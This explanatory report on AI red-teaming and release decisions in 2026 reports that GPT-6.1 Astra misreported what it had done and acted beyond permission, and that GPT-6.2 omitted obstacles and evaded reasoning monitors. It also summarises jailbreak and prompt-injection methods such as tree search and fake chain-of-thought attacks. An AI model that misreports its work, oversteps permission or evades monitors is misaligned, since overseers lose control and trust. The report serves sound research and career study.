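Three months later, OpenAI itself stopped a release. On September 28, the day before its annual developer conference, it confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026) reported the decision under the headline *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model had been due in October, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, and OpenAI had expected to put it into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex.

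The model was better than GPT-6 Astra at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without help, but OpenAI found that it had become worse in two ways. The model wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described this as a trade-off. A model that keeps stopping to ask for permission is safe but lazy, while one that pushes past every obstacle gets more done but may go beyond what the user authorised. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy, but OpenAI decided the loss of safety was too great.

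No attacker was involved, so the tools that brought Fable 5 back would have been much less useful here. A classifier can block requests for ransomware fairly well because they look different from ordinary work. A false progress report at the end of a legitimate task would be much harder to catch, since it may look exactly like a true one. Training the model differently is the more direct remedy, and OpenAI chose to put that effort into later models.

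The decision also shows that testing can now stop a release at a leading lab, whereas Feffer, Sinha and colleagues found in 2024 that none of the six red-teaming exercises they studied had led a developer to withhold a model. It is much less clear how serious a fault must be for OpenAI to withhold a model. It released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later. In the passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI reports that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (whether a model does what people want), but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. This fault is related to one of the two that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1. The new model was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests, and its resistance to jailbreaks had fallen before OpenAI adjusted its refusals.

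GPT-6.2's reporting problem may well have been milder. But Jain has publicly described a threshold without giving a number, so readers can't tell how close either model came to it.

### Who can require a test or stop a release

Labs write the first set of rules. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the published safety frameworks of twelve companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Nine of the frameworks set conditions under which the company would halt a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

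These conditions usually depend on both the model's abilities and its safeguards. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. At the "Critical" level, it also needs them during development. GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company strengthened its protections and released the model. The release followed the framework, but OpenAI, which wants to sell the model, also decides which safeguards are sufficient.

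California's Senate Bill 53 gives these promises some legal force by requiring large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Each developer still writes its own framework, including the thresholds.

The US government tests models mainly under agreements with developers. In May 2026 it announced that an interagency task force under CAISI would assess models for national-security risks before they went on sale. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to supply versions with few or no safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic had accepted similar terms in 2024.

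President Trump's executive order of June 2 built on this. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes classified tests run by the National Security Agency and a government review before release. The review can last up to 30 days, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). The scheme is voluntary, and Pillsbury, another law firm, notes that the order states that it creates no licensing or advance approval requirement for AI models.

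Ten days later, the same government took Fable 5 off the market through export controls. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as an escalation in how the United States uses those controls on AI. The strongest power over an American model in 2026 thus came from trade rules unconnected to the new testing scheme. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law, with clear criteria and technical evidence. The government's process didn't become much more open that summer. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that leading companies met officials at the White House in early August to clear up the confusion, and that the resulting rulebook stayed private, which annoyed smaller labs.

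The White House Accord of September 29 is public and voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The Accord does not specify a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method.

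Officials met the six signatories on December 3 to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls should be in place by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to have their board committees meet by then.

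*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is a little harsh, because directors would be in a difficult position if they ignored a serious failure found by an auditor. But the company chooses and presumably pays the auditor, and the published outline gives the auditor no power to block a release.

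The European Union has gone further towards a legal duty with its AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing and lets the European Commission order a model off the market. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet the Act's requirements. The code, as quoted by METR, requires signatories to define measurable levels of risk for each serious danger, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. This makes it harder to set a threshold after seeing the results.

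The code also gives 20 business days as a guide to how long an evaluation needs. SecureBio had four working days with GPT-6 Astra, a fifth of that. A short outside evaluation doesn't by itself break the code, because the figure is only a guide and a lab's own staff may have tested for much longer.

### Does commercial pressure decide?

Critics have long suspected that labs put revenue ahead of their safety frameworks. When OpenAI downgraded the risk of persuasion and deception in its framework in April 2025, Oren Etzioni, a former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that one had to wonder whether the company was "simply focused on chasing revenues". A safety researcher told the magazine that the change seemed reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test before release and OpenAI could address abuse through its terms of service.

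The short time outside testers get also supports the charge, since the main drawbacks of giving them a few more weeks would be the expense and falling behind competitors. OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra with weaknesses it had found and only partly fixed supports the charge too.

The labs answer that they now put safety first, and they can point to sacrifices they have made. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters at Astra's launch that "safety has to become our top priority" at this level of ability, according to Gulf News' *New GPT-6 Astra model promises powerful automation with tighter safeguards*. OpenAI had paused parts of its work on Astra in August. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) notes that this may have been the first time a leading lab publicly slowed a model because of its hacking skills. Jain said in a statement quoted by CNBC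 that OpenAI has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users, Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports. Anthropic accepted complaints about blocked requests, and says that keeping customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days has real costs.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence in the labs' favor. A company that cared only about revenue would have had good reason to show off a more capable model at its developer conference the next day. The faults weren't in any of the three areas that METR lists for OpenAI's framework (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement), so the framework's capability thresholds probably didn't force the decision. But GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks, so OpenAI had less to lose by skipping an upgrade. A model that deceives users about its work and exceeds its permissions could also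 drive away business customers, so OpenAI may have had both safety and commercial reasons for the decision.

These cases don't include a clear example of the harder kind, a model that is safe enough to sell well but too risky for the public. Outsiders could judge a lab's decision about such a model much better if the lab published its criteria before it ran the tests. For instance, OpenAI could state what rate of false progress reports would stop a release, and then publish the rate it found.

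## How closely small automated suites match expert attackers

Whether a small automated suite can adequately replace expert attackers depends on what its builder wants to find out. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that red-teaming still has no standard definition of success. A builder might want to check for known weaknesses, discover new ones, rank several models, or estimate how much real-world harm a system could lead to. The same suite can be good at some of these tasks and poor at others.

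### One researcher and three Claude models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) is a good test of what one person can do with free software. Its only author, Nicola Franco, heads a security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. Franco used the lab's open-source tool, HackAgent, to attack Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 with 7,826 harmful requests, on subjects from insults and copyright to malware and child safety. An open-weight model with its refusals removed served as the attacker. Franco later added Fable 5.1 as a target.

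The table gives the share of attacks that a panel of judges confirmed as successful.

| Kind of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tree search, which develops the most promising of several versions | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Repeated rewriting after each refusal | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
| One persuasive rewrite, with no feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises of the text | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

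The last row is the closest to a typical portfolio project. Only 17 of the 46,956 disguised requests sent to Fable 5 worked. Even if those 17 all came from different original requests, that would be 0.2% of the 7,826 originals, whereas tree search, a free program, succeeded on 393 of them, or about 5%. If attempts were independent, a builder who sent Fable 5 500 of the disguised prompts would have had about an 83% chance of seeing no successes, even though tree search could break the same model.

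Tree search can send more prompts per request, so its use of feedback may not explain the whole gap. Against Fable 5.1, feedback made little difference. A single persuasive rewrite, written without seeing any reply, did almost as well as a search.

The success rates depend heavily on the judges. While an attack ran, a scoring model marked replies that looked harmful, and the judges later reviewed only those. In Franco's original June version, three judges decided by majority vote and confirmed 1,620 successes against Opus 4.8 and 702 against Fable 5. One of the three counted 99% to 100% of the replies it saw as successes, so in practice a reply needed only one more vote. The revised version uses five judges from different companies and requires four to agree, which cut the totals to 1,315 and 620. These judges still differ widely, with GPT-6 Astra Pro calling 66.5% of the marked replies harmful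 and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 20.0%.

The panel can't recover a success that the scoring model missed, and nobody has checked a large sample by hand, though Franco read some of the unanimous verdicts on Fable 5.1. About a fifth of the confirmed replies opened with a refusal or a warning. Most of those then supplied the harmful content, so someone who checked only the first few lines would have misjudged them.

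Fable 5 also returned an empty reply to 44% of the tree-search and persuasion attacks, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among attacks that got a non-empty reply, tree search broke the two models at almost the same rate, 9.7% and 10.1%. Franco concludes that Fable 5 does better against this attack largely because it declines to answer more often. That seems right, but an attacker who gets an empty reply has still failed, and if Anthropic's filters caused the empty replies, they worked as intended.

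The study had no human attackers, but AISI's attack on Fable 5 allows a rough comparison. Tree search and persuasion together produced four confirmed successes against Fable 5 in cybersecurity, none of them on developing exploits. AISI's experts got answers about developing exploits within hours. The requests were different, and the study didn't model all the safeguards around a public product. But the missing safeguards should have made the automated suite's attacks more likely to succeed, so its near-zero score in cybersecurity is a poor guide to what experts could do.

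The study also covered only text replies, so it couldn't show how the models would behave over long tasks with software tools. Specialists didn't check whether the harmful answers would work in practice.

### Programs and people on the same targets

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared fixed attacks, search programs and people more directly. It tested 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

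Many of these tests used AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an agent does office work while reading text that contains hidden instructions. AgentDojo's standard fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, either alone or with any of seven added defences, so a builder who ran only that attack would have given all eight set-ups a perfect score. A search program succeeded against the same set-ups between 47% and 81% of the time.

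The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in every one of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attacked, while the program succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 queries per scenario.

The 100% is the combined success rate of a crowd, which can be high even if no member is an expert. If 300 people each had an independent 1% chance of breaking a scenario, at least one would succeed 95% of the time. The program's score is much closer to those of individuals. Three people tried all 29 scenarios, and the best of them succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the program, which beat the other two. Three people are too few for a firm conclusion. The program also had only one run at each scenario, and Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would have improved its score.

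In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), Mulla, Dawson and colleagues analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on Crucible, a public training site run by their company, Dreadnode. Many of the site's 30 challenges asked users to make a model reveal a secret. Users who automated at least part of their work solved 69.5% of the challenges they attempted, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. A program can check whether a secret string is correct, so judge error matters little here.

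The main weakness is that users chose their own method. People who can write an attack program may be more skilled or determined. The researchers also classified sessions partly by the number and timing of requests, so a persistent person was more likely to count as automated. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, and manual sessions averaged 8.0. Some of the gap might have closed if the manual users had made hundreds of attempts.

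Of the users, 41.1% never solved a challenge, so neither group was a panel of experts. The automation consisted of programs that users wrote or adapted for a particular challenge, rather than a standard suite they had downloaded and run. In more than half of the automated cases, users also worked on the challenge by hand. The study is good evidence that learning to write attack code is worthwhile, but weak evidence that a ready-made suite can replace an expert.

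OpenAI reported a stronger result for automated attackers in July 2026. It took scenarios from a prompt-injection contest held in late 2025, removed the attacks people had written, and had its own models write new ones against GPT-5.1. An ordinary GPT-5.5, asked for a single attack without practice, did about as well as the human attackers. It did better when it could practise on the target, and GPT-Red did best.

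This shows that a program can now beat the average contestant at one well-defined kind of attack. The comparison doesn't isolate the best contestants, who are the ones a lab would hire. GPT-Red had also trained against many of OpenAI's other models, although not on these scenarios. OpenAI cautions that GPT-Red isn't always better than people, who may think of scenarios or classes of attack that it would miss.

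These studies don't show that people generally beat programs. In October 2025 a strong individual did slightly better than a search program, but by July 2026 OpenAI's best automated attacker was well ahead of the average contestant. The fixed attack in AgentDojo did far worse than the search program on the same targets, so much of the gap between a typical portfolio suite and an expert may exist because the suite can't adapt.

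### Finding known weaknesses and new ones

An automated suite works well for checking for known weaknesses. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest measure of how much an expert adds. The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources. Software combined them at random into 1,000 attacks, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500 combinations by hand. The researchers called a combination universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas, such as biology or cyberattack.

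Against Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random attacks (63) and 77% of the expert's (385) were universal. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.8% of the random attacks (18) and 46% of the expert's (231) were universal. Knowing which old tricks work well therefore made an attack 12 times as likely to be universal against Grok and 26 times as likely against Gemini. But the random attacks still found the weaknesses cheaply, at an estimated $58 per universal jailbreak for Grok and $278 for Gemini.

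Neither method found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The expert had chosen all 500 combinations without tailoring them to any model and couldn't revise them after seeing the replies. So the study measures the value of an expert's knowledge, but not what an expert could achieve by studying one model for a week.

Fixed suites are much more effective when their attacks are fresh. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest that Gray Swan ran with AISI in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts on agents built from 22 models, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Automated judges gave the first verdicts, and participants could appeal to human experts. The organisers saved 4,700 of the best attacks as a benchmark. One saved attack per task was enough to break most models on 20% to 60% of the 44 tasks, and ten per task were enough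 on nearly all of them. The attacks also worked on two models that hadn't been in the contest.

A year later, old attacks did much worse. When OpenAI replayed human attacks from the late-2025 contest against GPT-5.6, none worked. GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 in the same kind of scenario succeeded just under 4% of the time, so the model still had weaknesses that the old attacks missed. Gray Swan's newer attacks, from contests in 2026, had an estimated 27% chance of breaking GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 tries. The tests aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a suite's publication date can matter more than its size.

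*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) found the same problem with published techniques. Its reproductions of four well-known methods failed in all 40 attempts on leading models. The original papers had reported high success rates, but mostly against older or weaker models. With 40 independent attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 7%, and the reproductions may have been less skillful than the original attacks.

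There is less evidence that automated attackers find new weaknesses. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among those their search program tried. The program succeeded by adapting familiar ideas to each defence. OpenAI says GPT-Red's "Fake Chain-of-Thought" attack, which imitates a model's own reasoning, was new when GPT-Red discovered it. But *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* had already listed imitation reasoning among the contestants' common strategies in 2025. People had therefore used the general idea first, though GPT-Red may have found a better version or reached the idea independently.

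Labs still seem to value human attackers. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, Gray Swan held its prompt-injection contest six times between late 2025 and August 2026, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its partners. Contests also supply training data and publicity, so the labs' involvement doesn't prove that people find attacks that software can't.

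A fixed suite can show that a known attack works on a product nobody has tested, though it can't produce a new class of attack. Such a finding may be new and urgent to the product's owner, even if it adds nothing to what researchers know about attacks.

### Ranking models and estimating risk

Fixed suites have a mixed record at ranking. In the work by Timm and colleagues, the random attacks and the expert's attacks revealed largely the same weaknesses in Grok and Gemini. Across the ten combinations of model and subject, the rank correlation between the two methods' success rates was 0.93, where 1 would mean the same order. The expert mostly exploited weaknesses that random search had already exposed, but did so more effectively.

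AgentDojo's results are less encouraging. When the eight set-ups are ranked by fixed-attack success and then by search success, the correlation between the two rankings is 0.83 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.39 for Llama 3.3, and 0.32 for a version of Llama trained to resist prompt injection. GPT-5 Mini's rankings can't be compared because the fixed attack's success rate was zero in every set-up. AgentDojo's fixed attack is a single template, so a varied suite would probably match the search rankings more closely, but it would also produce ties once every model resisted all its attacks.

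A fixed attack can rank models in roughly the right order and still badly understate how often they can be broken. The fixed attack broke the resistant version of Llama only 5% of the time, while the search program broke it 96% of the time.

The judging rule can also change the models' ranking. Across tree search and persuasion, Franco found that Fable 5 was the most robust of the three models regardless of how many of the five judges had to agree. Fable 5.1 was the least robust if at least three had to agree, but Opus 4.8 was the least robust if one or two votes were enough. The ranking also changes with the subject. Opus 4.8 failed most on phishing and ransomware, at 26.7%, and Fable 5.1 on psychological manipulation, at 45.6%. Fable 5 was the worst of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%. An overall ranking therefore depends partly on how many requests Franco included on each subject.

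Fable 5.1's poor result could also be due to the newer attacker model that Franco used to test it. Franco argues that a stronger attacker would have raised success rates about equally for every method, whereas the gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 disappears under tree search once empty replies are excluded. But the study's results still show a gap in that case, of 9.7% against 12.1%. Fable 5.1's regression against persuasion is too large to ignore, and rerunning the Fable 5 tests with the newer attacker would show how much of it is due to the model rather than the attacker.

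Estimating real-world risk is the hardest task for both experts and automated suites. Risk depends on how many people attack a system, how persistent they are, whether the harmful answers work and what happens next. An attack success rate does not measure any of these factors. On Crucible, for example, 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 48.8% of the challenges they tried. In Gray Swan's 2025 contest, about 3.4% of attempts succeeded, yet attackers broke every model on every target behaviour.

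A success rate can also exaggerate risk, because it applies to deliberate attacks with harmful requests, and most users aren't attackers. Franco warns that, with millions of interactions a day, rates like these would mean a steady stream of harmful outputs. That estimate depends mostly on the number of attackers, which the suite didn't measure. If one conversation in 100,000 were an attack of this kind and 5% of those worked, one conversation in two million would produce a confirmed harmful answer, though a large service might still produce some every day.

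The cost of finding a jailbreak is somewhat more informative, because it indicates who could afford one. But cost is only part of the risk, since a $58 jailbreak that produces useless instructions may do less damage than a $5,000 jailbreak that produces working instructions.

### Does finding nothing mean a system is safe?

If no attack in a suite succeeds, concluding that the system is safe still requires several assumptions, each of which can be wrong.

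One assumption is that the automated judge would have detected a successful attack. Timm and colleagues compared the judge with human labels on 600 replies. It wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the safe replies but missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. If those error rates applied to every attack, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach the study's 75% threshold. In biology the judge missed 33%, so even a jailbreak that always worked would score only about 67%. The problem is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because the most blatant successes are easier to recognise, and ten biology jailbreaks of the older Grok 4.3 did pass the threshold. But with a judge that misses this many jailbreaks, a result of zero could still leave out some strong attacks.

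The suite must also have tried enough attacks. It found no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 in 1,000 random combinations, which puts the 95% upper bound on the share that work at about 0.3%. The software could have drawn more than 100 million combinations, so around 300,000 could still work. An attacker needs only one, although finding it might take a lot of money and many suspicious requests.

More attempts wouldn't help if real attackers use methods that the suite leaves out. Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adapt to the target because running them against every model would have cost too much. Fable 5 resisted their whole suite and another tester's 30 public jailbreaks, but AISI got past its safeguards on single questions.

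The suite also has to test the system that people use. A builder may test a model through another company's API, without the finished product's filters or instructions, which could make the result too pessimistic. The result could also be too optimistic if the product connects the model to email and files that the suite didn't test. A clean result for one version may not hold for the next, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.2.

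Resistance to attack is only one part of safety. A model that refuses every jailbreak could still delete a user's files by mistake or falsely report that it finished a task.

A result with no successful attacks means only that this judge recognised no success when these attacks were tried this many times on this version of the system. That is fairly strong evidence against a weakness the suite would usually catch, but very weak evidence against one it would usually miss.

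### Are small suites worthless?

Small suites are useful even though experts can outperform them, because public attacks can still find flaws that companies haven't fixed. Some companies have fixed a great deal, but in July 2026 random combinations of mostly public ideas still broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A suite doesn't have to be large to catch weaknesses that common. If 6.3% of random combinations are universal, as with Grok 4.5, 50 of them have a 96% chance of including at least one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the chance is 60%, and it rises to 99% with 250 combinations. (The builder still has to try each combination on enough requests to tell whether it is universal.)

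A successful attack also needs much less statistical support than a clean result. One confirmed, repeatable success disproves the claim that a system always resists that kind of attack, whether or not the suite represents real attackers. Someone has to read the reply and check that it is harmful, but doesn't have to estimate an average.

Software can also test more kinds of harm and repeat the tests on later models. One researcher with an automated attacker covered 55 kinds of harm on two models and compared a third with them months later, which would have taken a human team far longer. Tree search succeeded about half as often on child-safety requests against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5, while persuasion worked much more often overall. An expert team with three days to test cyber safeguards would have missed both changes. Automated studies can still get expensive, and Franco abandoned one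 set of attacks on Fable 5.1 because of the cost.

What a result shows also depends on the target. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) presents a tool meant to cut testing from weeks to hours, and reports an 85% success rate over 674 attacks on Llama Scout, an open-weight model. Attacks that didn't use any of the tool's methods for altering the text still worked 80% of the time. The high score shows that this weak target needs better safeguards, but not whether the tool would match an expert against a well-defended model.

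A small suite may be most useful for deciding where an expert should spend time. If 50 random combinations all fail, the target probably isn't as vulnerable as Grok 4.5 was, and an expert can skip the familiar attacks and start with harder ones.

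## How the job differs from a solo project, and what a project can show

Someone working alone decides what to test and when to stop, and no company's release date depends on the result. Professional red-teamers usually work alongside the developers whose product they are attacking, and somebody else decides what happens to their findings. Two interview studies describe this work, although neither had much access to the leading labs.

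### Seventeen practitioners in China

For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who red-team generative AI systems or manage that work. Ten worked for technology companies, five were university researchers, and two worked on government-linked projects. Their average age was 26, and more than half had been red-teaming for less than a year.

One company tester spent only part of his day attacking the system. He read about new AI systems and threats, met colleagues to plan tests, set up the test environment and ran simulated attacks. He then wrote a report for other departments with suggested improvements. Several participants also did some of the defenders' work, such as locating faults and working out how to fix them.

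Others had much narrower jobs. One tester at a social media company made sure that an AI system commenting on users' posts avoided banned words. His team of four divided up the word list and discussed little else. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the bot would produce them.

Automated tools mattered less than a portfolio builder might expect. Of 15 participants, 11 had high hopes for these tools but didn't rely on them, and some called them inaccurate or unsuited to the work. But one tester used ChatGPT to write many versions of one piece of misinformation, and his team adopted the method.

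The main obstacles came from inside the organisation. Eleven participants described testing that began only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. Serious findings at that stage mean expensive changes and delay. One outsourced tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later.

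Another outsourced tester worked on weather software. When his team got the system to produce fake disaster reports, managers thought the reports might make good publicity on social media. The team then broke into the underlying system and paused the sensors that supplied the AI. The managers were furious and ordered the team to stop the attacks. The flaw was in the system's basic design, and the defenders could not fix it.

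Some companies did only what regulators were likely to enforce. An engineer at an online retailer said her company aimed to be the second-worst in its industry on AI safety, because regulators would go after the worst.

Red teams also tended to be small and junior. One government project had six junior testers to 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Most companies offered no formal psychological support to people who spent their days looking at harmful material. At the retailer, women gradually took over testing AI-generated pornography, partly because managers thought they were less likely than men to quit.

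It is hard to tell how much of this applies to a company like OpenAI or Anthropic. Ren and colleagues don't name the employers, and a virtual make-up app is very different from a frontier model. The keyword lists reflect Chinese rules on content. Both stories about managers who sided with the defenders come from outsourced testers who talked about weather software, so they may describe the same project, and they give only the testers' side.

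The same pressure exists outside China, though, because late findings are expensive to act on anywhere. SecureBio's four working days with GPT-6 Astra look much like a last check before release. But OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of what its tests found, so even late findings can change a release decision.

### Twenty-two people who build attack datasets

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues searched public websites for people who had released or studied red-teaming datasets. They invited 76 of them and interviewed the 22 who accepted. Fifteen were PhD students, and one was in high school. The researchers approached 16 people in industry, but only three agreed. The study excluded projects on security exploits, code generation and images, which are a large part of what labs now test. It is therefore a better guide to portfolio projects than to work inside a lab.

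Twelve participants created their own datasets and ten reused existing ones. Reusing a dataset saves time, but the user also adopts its makers' idea of harm. One participant removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because he disagreed with how its makers had labelled them. Another found that BeaverTails, a public set with more than 100 harmful actions, mostly reworded the same few. Nineteen of the 22 studied only single messages, although several thought longer conversations were closer to real use.

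Participants often struggled to decide whether an attack had worked. Two weren't sure whether printing the lyrics of an Ed Sheeran song would count as a copyright violation by a model. A researcher working abroad couldn't decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because his home and host countries had different laws. At a large lab, policy staff can settle such questions, but a solo builder has to choose a rule and explain it.

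None of the participants had worked with experts from outside computer science on red-teaming. Only eight had people check any of the results, partly because there were so many. One participant, who ran jailbreaking competitions, had collected more than two million chats from a single competition.

### The two kinds of work compared

The right-hand column describes a well-funded programme at a leading lab. As the interviews in China show, many paid red teams have much less.

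| | Solo project | Professional programme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target | A public or open-weight model, or a small application | An unreleased model or a whole product, sometimes with safeguards off |
| Threat model | Often just the categories in a public prompt list | Particular attackers, with particular aims and skills |
| Testers | One person, usually a programmer | Staff, subject experts, outside firms and attacker models |
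| Attacks | Mostly known ones, run once or twice | Known and new ones, rerun on later versions |
| Grading | An automated judge and perhaps some hand checks | Automated judges, policy staff and subject experts |
| Power to get things fixed | The builder can only report a problem in someone else's system | Testers can take it to the people who retrain or delay the model |
| Disclosure | The builder decides what to publish | The employer decides, and much stays private |

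A lab that tests an unreleased model can act on a finding before the public depends on the model, while a solo builder usually tests something already released.

Many solo projects start with a list of prompts and never specify who would send them or what that person would gain.

One person can't be an expert in virology, hacking and a dozen languages, so a solo project has to be narrow to be good. Limited expertise also makes it harder to grade the model's answers, especially in dangerous subjects.

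Most solo projects end with the write-up, while a lab keeps rerunning its attacks.

The power to get problems fixed is the hardest part of the job to reproduce in a solo project. Lab staff can at least ask for a model to be retrained, although the testers in China found that asking isn't always enough.

Disclosure is the only row where the solo builder may have the advantage. A builder can publish the code, labels and failed attempts, while an experienced professional may be unable to show an employer any of their best work.

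### What employers ask for

Job advertisements describe an employer's ideal candidate, who may differ from the person it hires. Some encourage people to apply even if they don't meet every requirement. These advertisements are still better evidence than career blogs, which often repeat each other.

Ordinary security skills matter more than a beginner might expect. In a vacancy last updated in August 2026, Anthropic asks for a red team engineer with experience in penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), red-teaming or application security, as well as in jailbreaking. The job includes simulating payment fraud and account manipulation and requires practical skill with standard tools for attacking websites, so someone whose only experience is with chatbots would have a lot to learn.

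OpenAI is more flexible about background for its *Red Team Specialist* vacancy, a cybersecurity post that pays $198,000 to $320,000. Applicants need depth in either cybersecurity or model evaluation, and a working knowledge of the other. The specialist has to distinguish a failed benchmark question from behaviour that would help a real attacker, taking into account what the attacker could get elsewhere. The specialist also measures wrongful refusals and explains the limits of a finding to people with different backgrounds.

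Several employers want applicants who can build tests others can rely on. OpenAI's *Researcher, Automated Red Teaming* vacancy, as copied by a job board, asks for reproducible experiments and for pipelines that are close to production quality "rather than just prototypes". Microsoft AI wants a product manager for model security with experience building evaluation systems or attack frameworks, "not just consuming them". A project that runs garak with its default settings and reports the score would do little to meet either requirement.

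The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for peer-reviewed publications and clean, documented research code in its *Misuse Red Team* vacancy, which closed on September 30. The vacancy was open to people at junior level and above, and most salaries were between £65,000 and £145,000. People of any seniority can leave their details on AISI's *Expression of Interest- Red Team* page if no current vacancy suits them.

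Specialist firms may be easier to join. Gray Swan asks for at least one year's experience for its *Red Team Engineer* job, which pays $110,000 to $185,000. Applicants must send a link to their portfolio, and the firm says it cares more about what they can do than about credentials. Skill in writing reports is among the main requirements, while coding to automate tests is a bonus. Trajectory Labs advertised a contract role of at least 30 hours a week.

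A project can't replace long professional experience. For its *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* vacancy, OpenAI asks for at least eight years of technical work on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The specialist also has to judge which information is too dangerous to share, and publishing a demonstration would be an irresponsible way to prove that skill.

The most detailed of these advertisements, from Anthropic, OpenAI, UK AISI and Gray Swan, emphasize finding something that others have missed and explaining why it matters. None of them mentions a high attack success rate.

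### What a project can show

A clear threat model shows that the builder can turn a vague worry, such as whether a chatbot is safe, into a question specific enough to test. For example, the builder could test whether a stranger can make an assistant reveal a customer's address by sending one email.

Code that other people can rerun is good evidence of engineering skill if the builder fixes the model version, stores every reply and documents the settings. It is less convincing now that an AI agent can write most of a small test suite. UK AISI warns that it may reject applicants who present AI-generated work as their own, and its selection process can include a technical assessment and a research interview. Gray Swan also sets applicants an assessment. A builder should therefore be able to explain every design choice without help.

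Validating the judge against hand labels shows that the builder knows its scores can be wrong. Publishing those labels is particularly useful because an employer can check a few of them in minutes.

The write-up should include a paragraph on the project's limits, naming the kinds of attack the builder didn't try and giving the uncertainty in the result. OpenAI lists explaining limitations among the skills it wants, even though it may feel like weakening the project.

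A finding that led to a fix is probably the strongest evidence a project can offer. It shows that somebody responsible for a real system thought the problem was worth their time, and that the builder explained it well enough for them to act. OpenAI asks for experience taking a finding to "a decision, mitigation, or follow-up test", and few solo projects reach that stage.

A solo project can't show how its builder would behave when a manager wants the red team to lose, or whether they could persuade a product team to delay a launch. It shows little about how well they would handle secret information or disturbing material for months. It can show that the builder found one new attack, but Anthropic asks for a track record, which takes longer to build.

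### A modest project that would meet this standard

The strongest public models are poor targets for most beginners. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000. Someone with $100 to spend would most likely find none, which would prove very little.

A small open-source application is a better target because its maintainers can accept a fix. Suppose the builder chooses an AI helpdesk assistant that reads customers' messages and can look up their records. The attacker is a stranger who can read the public code and send one message but can't log in. The attacker wants the assistant to reveal a customer's address.

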